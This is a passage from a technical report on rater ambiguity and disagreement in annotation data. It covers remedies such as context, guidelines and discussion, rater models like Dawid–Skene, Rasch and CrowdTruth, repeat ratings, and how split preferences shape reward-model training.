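Context could increase disagreement by making raters surer of different answers. Suppose two raters accept ranges of 0.20 to 0.70 and 0.30 to 0.80 when they see a comment alone. After reading the thread, one accepts 0.30 to 0.50 and the other 0.50 to 0.70. The average width of their ranges falls from 0.50 to 0.20, but their disagreement score rises from −0.30 to 0.20. Chen and Zhang suggest that something like this happened in the toxicity task, where context may have brought out different ideas of what toxicity means.

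Context sometimes made an item more ambiguous. Raters gave wider ranges for "bank" and "money" after they read a sentence about someone sitting on the bank of a river. Chen and Zhang consider this a real increase in uncertainty, since raters had previously overlooked that meaning. But when a word had several meanings, the researchers picked one at random for the example sentence, so the sentence may have changed the question instead of clarifying it.

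Similarly, on the most disputed word pairs, the guidelines reduced disagreement but significantly increased ambiguity. One guideline was that opposites such as "light" and "dark" are similar, while others concerned causes and effects or words that form a natural progression. Chen and Zhang think these guidelines made raters consider relationships they would otherwise have ignored. Raters could also disagree about which guideline applied, for example whether two words were a cause and its effect or two steps in a progression.

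The toxicity guidelines were either narrow or vague. One said that statements about policies rather than people aren't toxic, but it applied to few comments. Another said that condescending statements are likely to be toxic, but raters may not agree about what is condescending. Across all 50 items in a task, the guidelines had no significant effect on ambiguity or disagreement, though the averages of both rose slightly.

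Chen and Zhang also simulated giving each item only the remedy it seemed to need. They replaced the ratings of the most ambiguous tenth with those from the context group, and the ratings of the most disputed tenth with those from the guideline group. Items in both tenths got the context group's ratings, and all other items kept their original ratings. Average ambiguity and average disagreement both fell in both tasks, but not significantly. The largest changes were an 8.7% fall in disagreement for word pairs and a 6.4% fall in ambiguity for comments.

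These changes were bound to be small, because at least 80% of the items stayed the same. If the five most ambiguous comments were twice as ambiguous as the average comment, reducing their ambiguity by 25.7% would lower the overall average by only about 5%. A test with 50 items could easily miss a drop that small. Chen and Zhang tested only one round of changes, but they recommend several small rounds, since discussion may work better on a disputed item once context has made it less ambiguous.

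Giving new guidelines only to raters of disputed items would also make the ratings less calibrated. Suppose "light" and "dark" are in the most disputed tenth, but "hot" and "cold" are not. New raters learn that opposites are similar, so they give "light" and "dark" a high score, while "hot" and "cold" keep their low score from the old guidelines. Raters may agree on each score, but the two scores are no longer comparable. To avoid this, a team would have to collect new ratings for every item the new guidelines affect.

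### Extreme scores tend to fall anyway

Part of the improvement in the top tenths may be regression to the mean. An item can get an extreme score because it is unusual or because of chance, and chance can have a large effect when each item has only five ratings. For example, several cautious raters may happen to judge the same item. When new people rate it, the chance effect usually disappears, and the score moves toward the average even if nothing else has changed.

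The expected fall depends on the reliability of the scores, or how little of their variation is noise. In an invented example, the average ambiguity score is 0.30, the five most ambiguous items average 0.50, and the reliability is 0.6. New raters would be expected to give those five items an average of

0.30 + 0.6 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.42.

That is a fall of 16% without any remedy, which isn't far from the 21.4% that Chen and Zhang report for word pairs.

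Regression to the mean should also have lowered scores when new people rated items with the remedy that didn't match the problem. But ambiguity didn't fall significantly when they rated the most ambiguous items with guidelines, and disagreement didn't fall significantly when they rated the most disputed items with context. This is only a partial check, but it suggests that the matching remedies had some effect of their own.

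This comparison has two weaknesses. First, Chen and Zhang report significant differences only between each matching remedy and the original ratings, not between the two remedies, so the other remedy could also have lowered the scores, but by less. Second, the other remedy may have raised the scores. If guidelines make items more ambiguous, as they did for disputed word pairs, that increase could have hidden a drop in scores that would have happened without them.

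The results for all items are more convincing, because nobody chose those items for their high scores. Context still reduced average ambiguity in both tasks, but guidelines did not reduce average disagreement in either. So the only evidence that guidelines work comes from five word pairs and five comments, which the researchers selected for extreme scores. The guidelines also came from discussions of items in the same dataset, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would help with new items.

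Having another group re-rate the items under the original instructions would have shown how much the scores fall without a remedy. Choosing the top tenth from one set of ratings and measuring the change against a second set would also have solved the problem.

### What happens when raters talk

The raters in Chen and Zhang's experiment only read guidelines that other people had written. Discussion has had larger effects when raters took part in it themselves and the questions had correct answers. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) paired crowdworkers who had given different answers and let them argue in a chat. In one task, workers decided whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a certain place. The rules were harder than they sound. For example, workers could conclude that a national official lives in the country, but not that a city official lives in the city.

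The discussions raised the workers' average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points. Workers in a comparison group read a written argument for the other answer and reconsidered alone, and their accuracy rose by 6.8 points. In a second task, a word game with seven to ten possible answers, discussion raised accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%. Only 12 workers played the game, and it had no comparison group.

Each discussion took about 225 seconds of worker time, compared with 14 seconds for reconsidering alone, partly because workers had to wait for a partner to reply. Chen, Bragg and colleagues recommend discussion for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions. For ordinary training data, they say it may be cheaper to collect more labels and accept some noise.

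The benefits of discussion may not carry over to later items. After the sentence task, workers answered four new questions alone. Those who had discussed earlier questions got 73.9% right, compared with 66.7% for workers who had seen no arguments, but the difference was not significant. In the discussions, 79% of changed answers came from workers who found an argument about the particular case convincing, and only 18% from workers who had learned something about the rules. An argument about one case can change a worker's answer without teaching a rule that applies to later items. Workers' reliance on such arguments may also help explain why general guidelines had so little effect in Judgment Sieve.

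Chen's dissertation presents Cicero as a way to resolve disagreement, but the experiments tested it on questions with one correct answer. When two workers answer such a question differently, at least one is wrong, and many workers will withdraw a mistake when someone points it out. The experiments therefore show that discussion is good at correcting rater error, but they didn't test what it does when careful people hold different views.

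Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied both situations. Their 316 crowdworkers judged either whether a product review was sarcastic or whether a sentence showed that a person had lived or died in a place. Workers first labelled the texts alone, then joined groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. After two rounds of discussion, each worker privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable". The researchers counted a disagreement as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same label.

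They then looked at which disagreements the 308 remaining groups resolved. Groups were less likely to agree if their members called the case subjective, thought the definition was fuzzy or saw evidence for both answers. Subjectivity had the largest effect. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of agreement were about 88% lower if everyone in the group called the case subjective than if nobody did. If a group would otherwise have a 70% chance of agreeing, that would reduce its chance to about 21%.

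However, workers gave these reasons after the discussion, so a team can't use them to decide which items to discuss, though they help explain the results. Someone who has just failed to persuade two others may also call the case subjective because of that failure. Before the discussion, workers also predicted whether others would agree with them. Their predictions were better than chance for the sentences but not for sarcasm, where they would have been more useful.

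Discussion made labels more accurate on the 25 sentences with known answers. Workers who reconsidered without discussion did not improve significantly, even when they could see that others disagreed. The comparison groups had only 24 and 26 workers, and the researchers left "irresolvable" answers out of the accuracy calculation. If workers used that option mostly for hard cases, leaving those answers out would raise the measured accuracy.

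### Agreement and minority views

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, argues that majority voting silences minority views in subjective tasks such as toxicity rating. It presents discussion as an alternative because discussion also records the reasons behind a label. But people can agree in a discussion without changing their minds. Schaekermann and colleagues cite earlier research in which participants moved closer together for reasons that ranged from real agreement to appeasement. Paid raters have a further reason to give in. Munir and colleagues describe workers who suppress their own view and guess what the requester wants because they fear they won't be paid otherwise.

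In Schaekermann and colleagues' study, groups that began split two to one ended with the majority's label about half the time. The researchers take this as evidence that their method discouraged people from simply following the majority. But the other groups include those that never agreed as well as those in which the dissenter won, so the result doesn't show that a lone dissenter is as persuasive as a majority of two.

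Guidelines raise the same concern more strongly, because the raters who follow them had no part in the discussion. In Chen and Zhang's experiment, two people could write a guideline that every later rater had to follow. Suppose comment B harshly attacks a policy. Rater 3 gives it 0.80 to 0.90 because they hear contempt for the people the policy protects. The team then adds a guideline that statements about policies aren't toxic, and all three raters give the comment 0.10 to 0.20. The disagreement score falls from 0.20 to −1.80, whether rater 3 has changed their mind or is only following the rule.

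Like anchors placed by a requester, this suits a platform applying its policy, but not a team that wants to know what people think. Schaekermann and colleagues recommend incentives that discourage stubbornness when a question has a correct answer. When several answers are valid, they recommend encouraging raters to defend their interpretation and to change it only for a good reason, such as someone pointing out a false assumption.

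A team that adds a guideline can also keep the original ratings. Schaekermann and colleagues published the labels from before and after each discussion and the discussion messages, so other researchers can see who changed their answer and what the remaining dissenters argued.

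## Separating the sources without ranges

Most datasets hold one score per rater per item and no ranges. Statistical models can use these scores to estimate how strict each rater is, but they generally can't distinguish a rater's lasting view of an item from a passing impression unless some raters score the same item twice.

### The parts of a rating

Analysts often write a score as a sum:

rating = overall mean + item effect + rater severity + item-by-rater effect + momentary noise.

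The item effect is how far the item lies from the average item. Rater severity is how much higher or lower the rater scores everything. The item-by-rater effect is the rater's lasting view of this item, and momentary noise is whatever would change if the same rater scored it again.

In an invented example, the average comment has a toxicity of 0.30, this comment is 0.20 more toxic than average, and the rater usually scores 0.05 higher than others. These add up to a predicted score of 0.55, but the rater gives 0.70. The remaining 0.15 could come from the rater's firm view of this kind of comment or from a mistake in moving the slider.

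Severity is fairly easy to estimate if raters score the same items. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four raters scored teams' proposals, and the raters' average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Krippendorff's alpha, which counts such differences as disagreement, was close to zero. But the raters' scores correlated at 0.35 to 0.55, so they partly agreed about which teams were better. Every rater scored every proposal, so severity affected all teams equally. If each team had a different rater, a weak team could have come out ahead by getting the most lenient rater.

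Correlations have the opposite weakness, because they ignore severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested language models that score essays. On one set of essays, every model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.47 to 0.56, yet the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Differences in severity can also be small, as on another set, where pairs of trained human raters differed on average by only 0.7% to 1.0% of the scale.

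The item-by-rater effect and momentary noise are harder to separate. If each rater scores an item once, the two appear as a single leftover, such as the 0.15 above, and adding more raters doesn't separate them. For example, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people each rate how harmful 150 prompts were. The 15,000 ratings give good estimates of prompt effects and rater severity, but they can't separate the item-by-rater effect from noise because no rater scored the same prompt twice.

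Repeated ratings solve the problem because everything except the noise cancels when we subtract one rating from the other. If σ² is the variance of the noise, then

variance of (first rating − second rating) = 2σ².

Suppose the leftovers have a variance of 0.040 and the differences between repeated ratings have a variance of 0.030. The noise variance is then 0.015, which leaves 0.025 for the item-by-rater effect.

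Researchers can recover part of the item-by-rater effect without repeat ratings if it follows a pattern across many items. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed ratings of harmful language with a model that gives every item and every rater its own effect. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no rater trait such as age or gender had a clear effect on its own. In one of them, however, hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters'. The model can detect this item-by-rater effect because many raters and comments share it, but it can't distinguish one person's view of one comment from noise.

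### What repeated ratings add

If raters pick their scores evenly from their ranges, the earlier formula for a range's variance, w²/12, also gives the noise variance that repeated ratings should show. That variance is 0.053 for comment A and 0.0008 for comment B. Two scores from the same rater would differ by 0.27 on average for A and by 0.03 for B, so repeated ratings could distinguish the comments even though the original scores were identical.

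But a team needs several raters to repeat an item before it can judge how ambiguous the item is. A single rater of comment A has about a 23% chance of landing within 0.10 of their first score by luck, which would make them look as sure as the raters of comment B. The chance that all three raters of A do so is about 1%.

Repeat ratings can also miss ambiguity entirely, because they record only the scores a rater gives, not the range the rater would accept. A rater who would accept anything from 0.10 to 0.90 may choose 0.50 every time out of habit or because they remember their first score. Repeat ratings can also exaggerate ambiguity, because some of the variation between them comes from slips and changes of mood.

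Paying for repeat ratings also gives a less precise average score than spending the same money on new raters. With the variances above, the average has an error variance of 0.040/10 = 0.0040 if ten people each rate an item once, and 0.025/5 + 0.015/10 = 0.0065 if five people each rate it twice. Educational researchers call this kind of planning generalizability theory. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) used it to predict a reliability of 0.81 for two human raters scoring two writing tasks, and 0.71 for two AI raters.

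Some raters agree with themselves much better than with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a substantial delay, with the answers in reverse order, every new score was within one point of the old one. The alpha for agreement between people was only 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. This points to stable differences between raters, but the two measures aren't directly comparable, since two people can stay within a point of each other on most items and still have a low alpha.

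Even an expert can disagree with their own earlier labels. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment does in the story, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert had designed the labels and repeated the work at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Cohen's kappa between the expert's attempts (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their labels.

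In two of the myths, the expert often started the same label one step earlier or later than before. Kappa counts such a near miss as a disagreement, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the rater was careless. But the study had only one reader, so it can't show whether other people would do the same.

Repeats are harder to interpret when people choose between two answers. In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If someone picks their favoured answer with probability p each time, two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)². A match rate of 68% therefore fits people who pick their favourite 80% of the time in every comparison, but it also fits people who are certain about 36% of the comparisons and choose at random in the rest.

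The 68% isn't enough to tell which description is right, and some of the mismatches may be ties in the retest. The researchers used the retest to justify keeping only the "much better" preferences for their reward model, which left 291 comparisons. This makes the data more consistent but removes the comparisons people found difficult.

### Models of raters and items

When a dataset has no repeats, analysts have to replace the missing information with assumptions. Three well-known models make quite different ones.

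Dawid and Skene's model, from 1979, assumes that every item has one true label. Each rater has a table of error rates, which gives the probability of each answer for each true label. The raters' mistakes are independent once we know the true label. Since nobody knows the true labels or the error rates at the start, the algorithm alternates between them:

1. Guess the labels, for example by majority vote.
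2. Estimate each rater's error rates as if those labels were true.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to accurate raters.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

Suppose half of all comments are toxic. One rater is right 90% of the time and calls a comment toxic, while two raters who are right 60% of the time say it isn't. The probability that it is toxic is

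(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.80.

The accurate rater outweighs the other two, which is useful if the question has a correct answer and some raters are careless. But if people disagree about what counts as toxic, the model treats the difference as error. Someone who consistently holds a minority view gets high error rates, and their answers then count for less. The 0.80 is the model's confidence in a label that it assumes exists, not a measure of how ambiguous the comment is or how many people find it toxic. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same objection to modeling rater reliability in preference data, because the rater may have no stable preference to recover.

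Many-facet Rasch models, which Linacre introduced in 1989, replace the true label with a position on a scale. With a single question, the probability that a rater picks level k rather than the level just below it is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − s − t))),

where θ is the item's position, s is the rater's severity and t is the difficulty of reaching level k. In these models, a severe rater gives low scores, like a strict examiner. If θ = 1 and t = 0, a rater with s = 0 picks the higher level 73% of the time, and one with s = 1 picks it 50% of the time. The model can therefore correct an item's score if it happened to get strict raters.

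The basic version assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that each rater applies the same strictness to every item. Without an item-by-rater effect, it can't represent someone who is lenient about swearing but strict about sarcasm. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) adds this effect and lets raters differ in consistency. It also allows for fatigue, learning and the influence of the item the rater has just scored.

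Mignemi and colleagues' model can estimate the item-by-rater effect without exact repeats if raters answer several questions about each item. A rater who judges one comment unusually harshly on every question probably has a view of that comment. But the answers come from the same sitting, so a bad mood or a hasty first impression could affect them all and look like a lasting view. The model was applied to judgments of smells and of health-care professionals, so its performance on AI training data is unknown.

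CrowdTruth, by Dumitrache and colleagues, assumes neither a true label nor a common scale. It gives quality scores to items, raters and labels, and each score affects the others. An item's score is the average similarity between its raters' answers, with more weight on good raters and clear labels. A rater's score depends on how closely they match other raters, with more weight on clear items. A label's score depends on how likely one rater is to choose it when another does. All scores start at 1, and the algorithm recalculates them until they stabilize.

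For example, suppose two raters call a comment toxic and a third doesn't. Of the three rater pairs, one has a similarity of 1 and two have a similarity of 0, so the comment's score starts at 0.33. If the third rater's quality falls to 0.5 because of disagreements elsewhere, that rater's two pairs count half as much. The comment's score then rises to 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.50, which makes it look clearer.

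That is a reasonable correction if the third rater is careless. If the third rater belongs to a small group with a different view, it hides a real disagreement. CrowdTruth uses only agreement between raters, so it can't tell which is true. The table shows how each model would treat rater 3, who gave comment B a score of 0.85 and was sure of it:

| Model | Assumption about items | Treatment of rater 3 |
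|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | Each has one true label | Probably wrong if most raters disagree |
| Basic many-facet Rasch | Each has one position on a scale | Gives high scores in general, or made a random deviation |
| CrowdTruth | Clear items produce similar answers | Lower quality if they often differ from others |

None of the three would treat rater 3 differently if the rater had been unsure, as with comment A.

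### Do raters have a preference at all?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers during conversations. PluriHarms is Li and colleagues' set of harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to measure how similar the prompts were, and counted a pair of similar prompts as inconsistent if the same rater's scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found inconsistent ratings in 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%).

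These figures don't measure self-consistency on identical items. Almost all of the 136 flagged PRISM pairs had the same prompt, but only 65 also had the same answer. In the other 71, the rater may have liked one answer better. The PRISM rate also depends heavily on the choice of pairs. In a repeat analysis with the same similarity threshold and a pool of 43,933 pairs, 54.9% were inconsistent.

The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the prompts in four pairs differed in ways that should affect the score. In the three pairs they considered equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

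Even those three pairs may not be fully equivalent. In one pair, both requests asked for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, but raters gave the first an average of 79.6 and the second 64.7, which suggests that many saw a real difference. The evidence is better for two questions about finding weaknesses in an app. Their averages were nearly equal (48.2 and 49.3), yet 22.2% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart.

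To study the causes, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 in which the same person had rated the same answer from the same model. They sorted these cases into four types:

| Type | Meaning | Cases | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no real preference | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a preference on the spot | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
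| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the item or task | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though it may be unsettled | 1 | Use for training |

One person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference, because the answer could seem balanced one day and evasive the next. In this report's terms, a constructed preference is close to item ambiguity, while a measurement artifact is mostly rater error.

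The taxonomy is useful, but 44 cases are too few to show how common each type is, and all were chosen because their scores differed. The sorting also relied on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference, and they classed all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes largely because they thought nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. PRISM ratings come from whole conversations, so a rater may also have scored the same reply differently because of what came before it.

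### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent raters affect the final labels. PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so they grouped its prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater, they divided the variance of their scores within a theme by the variance of random sets of that rater's scores. They treated a low ratio as a sign of consistency. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65.

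The ratio may partly measure how finely a rater distinguishes between prompts. Li and colleagues wrote their prompts to range from harmless to dangerous. Suppose one rater gives five prompts on a theme 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, while another gives all five 90. The second rater looks more consistent and has a higher average, but the first may have read the prompts more carefully. Removing people with high ratios could therefore remove those who make the finest distinctions.

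The main text reports that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority label (harmful or not) for 18.6% of prompts. But in the appendix's simulated panels of five raters, using only the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half flipped 11 (7.3%). These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which may be where the 18.6% comes from. Small changes in the panel can also flip the labels of prompts near the cutoff, so a flip doesn't show that the original label was wrong.

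Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the objection that a more flexible statistical model could absorb the noise. They argue that a rater with no preference and a rater whose preference depends on the wording need different treatment, even if their scores vary equally. This is a good reason to investigate the cause, though a model with suitable data could represent both kinds of rater. They also argue that averaging won't remove the inconsistency because it pushes harm scores in one direction. This argument is weaker because it depends on the ratio within themes.

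Another objection is that the raters were inattentive. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that the inconsistencies remain among raters who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the type of content. But a rater who passes these checks can still lapse on a particular item. The researchers accept that nobody has yet shown how common these problems are across datasets, or whether filtering raters improves a reward model.

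They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, five raters score 2,000 items each at $0.50 per rating, which costs $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 ratings and $250.

The recommended minimum is 15 to 20 repeats per rater. If 5% of items are repeated, that requires 300 to 400 items, more than many crowdworkers rate. Even twenty repeats give only a rough estimate of a rater's consistency. If someone matches their earlier answer 75% of the time, the standard error is about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify people who answer at random, but not to rank the others. If the repeats are scattered randomly over the dataset, few items will have enough of them to measure ambiguity.

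### Asking raters to check their own labels

Repeated ratings show that a rater changed their answer, but not which answer was the mistake. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) addressed this by having raters explain their labels and later judge the explanations. Four raters labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They could choose several labels for a pair, whereas a forced choice can hide part of a rater's response set. They wrote one sentence to justify each label.

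At least a month later, the same people saw all the labels and explanations, including their own, without names. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if everyone who had proposed it rejected their own explanation. If at least one of them still accepted their own explanation, the label counted as legitimate variation.

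In one pair, the first sentence says a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for an advertising insert, and the second says inserts can cost as much as $5. One rater said the second sentence follows from the first, one saw a contradiction, and two chose "neither". In the second round, the raters who had chosen "follows" and "contradiction" rejected their own explanations, so only "neither" remained.

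Raters stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations, or 88.6%. Discarding the rest eliminated 129 of the 878 distinct labels, and 37.6% of the sentence pairs contained at least one error. Agreement between raters, measured with a version of Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50. The average sentence pair still had 1.5 valid labels, which means much of the original disagreement remained. These rates would probably be lower in an ordinary dataset, because the pairs came from a collection in which earlier raters had disagreed.

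This method comes closer than the statistical models to the definition of an error as a rating the rater would withdraw on reflection. But raters also saw other people's explanations, so some may have changed their minds rather than noticed a mistake. In the newspaper example, two of the other three raters accepted the explanation for "contradiction" even though the rater who wrote it had rejected it. A rater can also misread an item the same way twice and approve a wrong label.

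Using the other raters as judges would be stricter. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues kept only explanations that at least two of the other three raters accepted, agreement rose to 0.69. The rule itself produces most of that increase, because it removes labels that most of the other raters reject. It would also remove a sincere minority view.

Explanations can also reveal differences that labels don't show. In about 13% of the dataset in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), people chose the same label but understood the text differently. Agreement scores would count these cases as full agreement.

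The main drawback is time, since each rater in VariErr spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second. Weber-Genzel and colleagues therefore tested whether software could find the errors from the sentences and labels. Existing error-detection methods did much worse than people or GPT models. GPT-4 was the best automatic method but did worse than people, though newer models may do better.

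### Predicting disagreement from the text

A cheaper approach is to predict which items will divide raters before anyone rates them. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) trained small neural networks on comments that people had rated for offensiveness, hate speech or toxicity. The networks used only a comment's text to predict either the variance of its ratings or their full distribution.

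The predicted and actual variances had rank correlations of about 0.3 to 0.45, so the text carries some information about disagreement, but not enough to replace raters. On the toxicity data, the models scored 0.92 out of 1 on the F₁ measure for predicting whether raters would differ at all. A program that always predicted a difference would score the same, because raters differed on about 85% of those comments.

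The "actual" variance is itself a rough estimate, which is part of the difficulty. If ratings follow a normal distribution, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 71% of the true value with five raters and 45% with 11. The correlations were highest for the hate speech data, which had about 11 raters per comment, while the other two datasets had four or five. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the number of raters may not be the reason.

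High variance can come from ratings spread across the scale or from two opposing camps. Zhang and Çöltekin therefore propose an opposition index. If L, M and H are the shares of raters who give low, middle and high scores, then

opposition = 2 × min(L, H) × (1 − M).

The index is 1 when half the raters choose each end and 0 when nobody chooses one of the ends. In one of the paper's examples, a comment objects to men who call their girlfriends insulting names. Three raters found it inoffensive and two found it offensive, perhaps because it repeats the insults. This gives L = 0.6 and H = 0.4, so the index is 0.8.

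The models could distinguish comments with no opposition from those with some, but they underestimated how divided the most divided comments were. When the true index was close to 1, they predicted about 0.4. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that such comments were too rare in the training data, and that a few careless raters can make a comment look more divided than it is. The division may also depend on the raters' politics or experience, which a model can't infer from the comment.

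The index also can't separate ambiguity from disagreement. Comments A and B each have one low, one middle and one high score, so both get 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.44. A model trained on these values could still help a team decide where to collect more ratings, repeats or ranges. But if the team sends only the comments with the highest predictions to extra raters, it may miss some of the comments people disagree about most.

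## Training reward models on ambiguous and disputed labels

Most reward models learn from comparisons. When raters split over which of two answers is better, the usual training method moves the two scores closer together, whether the raters were unsure or firmly disagreed. Newer methods also predict a spread for each score, but those tested so far don't separate these two causes. It is also unclear how much careful labels add, because a larger number of cheaper ones can work as well.

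### What a split vote does to the scores

Suppose a reward model scores answer A higher than answer B by a gap of z. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater will pick A with probability σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). If a rater does pick A, the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

−log σ(z).

If several raters judge the pair and a share p of them pick A, their average loss is

−p log σ(z) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(z)).

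Here the soft label is the share p, such as 0.65, while a majority vote would round it up to a hard label of 1. The average loss changes with z at the rate σ(z) − p, so it is lowest when σ(z) = p, which means

z = log(p / (1 − p)).

The fitted gap is therefore the log-odds of the share of raters who prefer A. If three of four raters pick A, the gap is log 3, or 1.10. If all four pick A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so developers need another way to limit the gap, such as a penalty on large scores. Using the majority vote for a three-to-one split causes the same problem, because it changes the label from 0.75 to 1.

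Developers usually pool the choices of people who want different things. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes this formally: each rater has their own reward for each answer and chooses with some random noise, but one reward model has to fit everyone's choices. Suppose that 70% of raters have a reward gap of +2 between A and B, and 30% have a gap of −2. The first group picks A 88% of the time and the second 12% of the time, so the overall share is

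0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.65,

and the fitted gap is 0.63. Now suppose instead that every rater has a gap of 0.63. Each of them picks A 65% of the time, and the fitted gap is again 0.63.

| | Divided raters | Raters who all lean slightly to A |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' own gaps | +2 for 70%, −2 for 30% | +0.63 for everyone |
| Choices for A | 65% | 65% |
| Fitted gap | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Same choice when a rater repeats the pair | 79% | 55% |

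More single comparisons of A and B would only make the 65% more precise. Repeated comparisons by the same raters would distinguish the two groups, as the last row shows, but the standard loss does not use rater identity.

A small gap in reward can still have a large effect on the language model. Training usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The ideal result of this training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. If A and B start out equally likely and λ is 0.1, a gap of 0.63 makes A about 540 times as likely as B. This is harmless if all raters slightly prefer A, but if 30% of them firmly reject A, they will almost always get it anyway.

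The fitted gap also differs from the average of the raters' own gaps, which is 0.8 for the divided raters. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that with unlimited data the standard method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other answers, so it depends more on how often people prefer the answer than on how much they care.

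Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose including this information reduces the benefit to each well-off user by 1 point and increases it by 10 for each low-income user. If 80% of users are well off, including it raises the average benefit by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But if everyone chooses in their own interest, 80% of the choices favor leaving it out, and the fitted gap is −1.39.

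Borda count is not always the worse rule, because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note, giving more weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

### Which diagnosis fits preference data

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why raters disagree in two datasets of chatbot answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. They called a pair divergent if raters preferred different answers, unless every rater saw at most a slight difference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divergent.

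The researchers then sorted samples of divergent pairs by cause, and a pair could have several causes. Raters wanted different amounts of detail in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Different formatting preferences contributed to the disagreement in 20% and 32%, respectively. The prompt was ambiguous in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers contributed in 14% and 24%.

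Differences in taste look like rater disagreement, while an unclear prompt suggests item ambiguity. But the researchers inferred these causes from the text without asking the raters. One rater may have noticed only one reading of an unclear prompt and felt sure of their choice, and another may have had no strong view about length.

Many public datasets don't allow this kind of analysis. HelpSteer2's original release left out the pairs with high disagreement and included only combined scores. Zhang and colleagues later published the individual scores with the creators' support. *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out that no two people rate the same item in PRISM, so it can't show disagreement about a particular answer.

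### If raters are unsure

The reward model shouldn't learn a firm preference from a pair that raters find ambiguous. The simplest way to prevent this is to let raters call a tie and count it as half a vote for each answer. Under the earlier tie formula with θ = 2, raters who all lean slightly to A would call a tie 31% of the time, compared with 15% for the divided raters. The number of ties is therefore some evidence of whether raters share a slight preference or are divided.

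Tie labels are unreliable because raters differ in how readily they call ties. *SoliReward* (2025), which covers reward models for generated video, argues that a tie option is hard to standardise and doesn't fully remove the ambiguity. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) gave raters of short game clips two options, "equally good" and "cannot be compared". A developer could count "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and leave out pairs marked "cannot be compared".

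Raters can also say how much better one answer is. The developer can then add a margin m to the loss:

−log σ(z − m).

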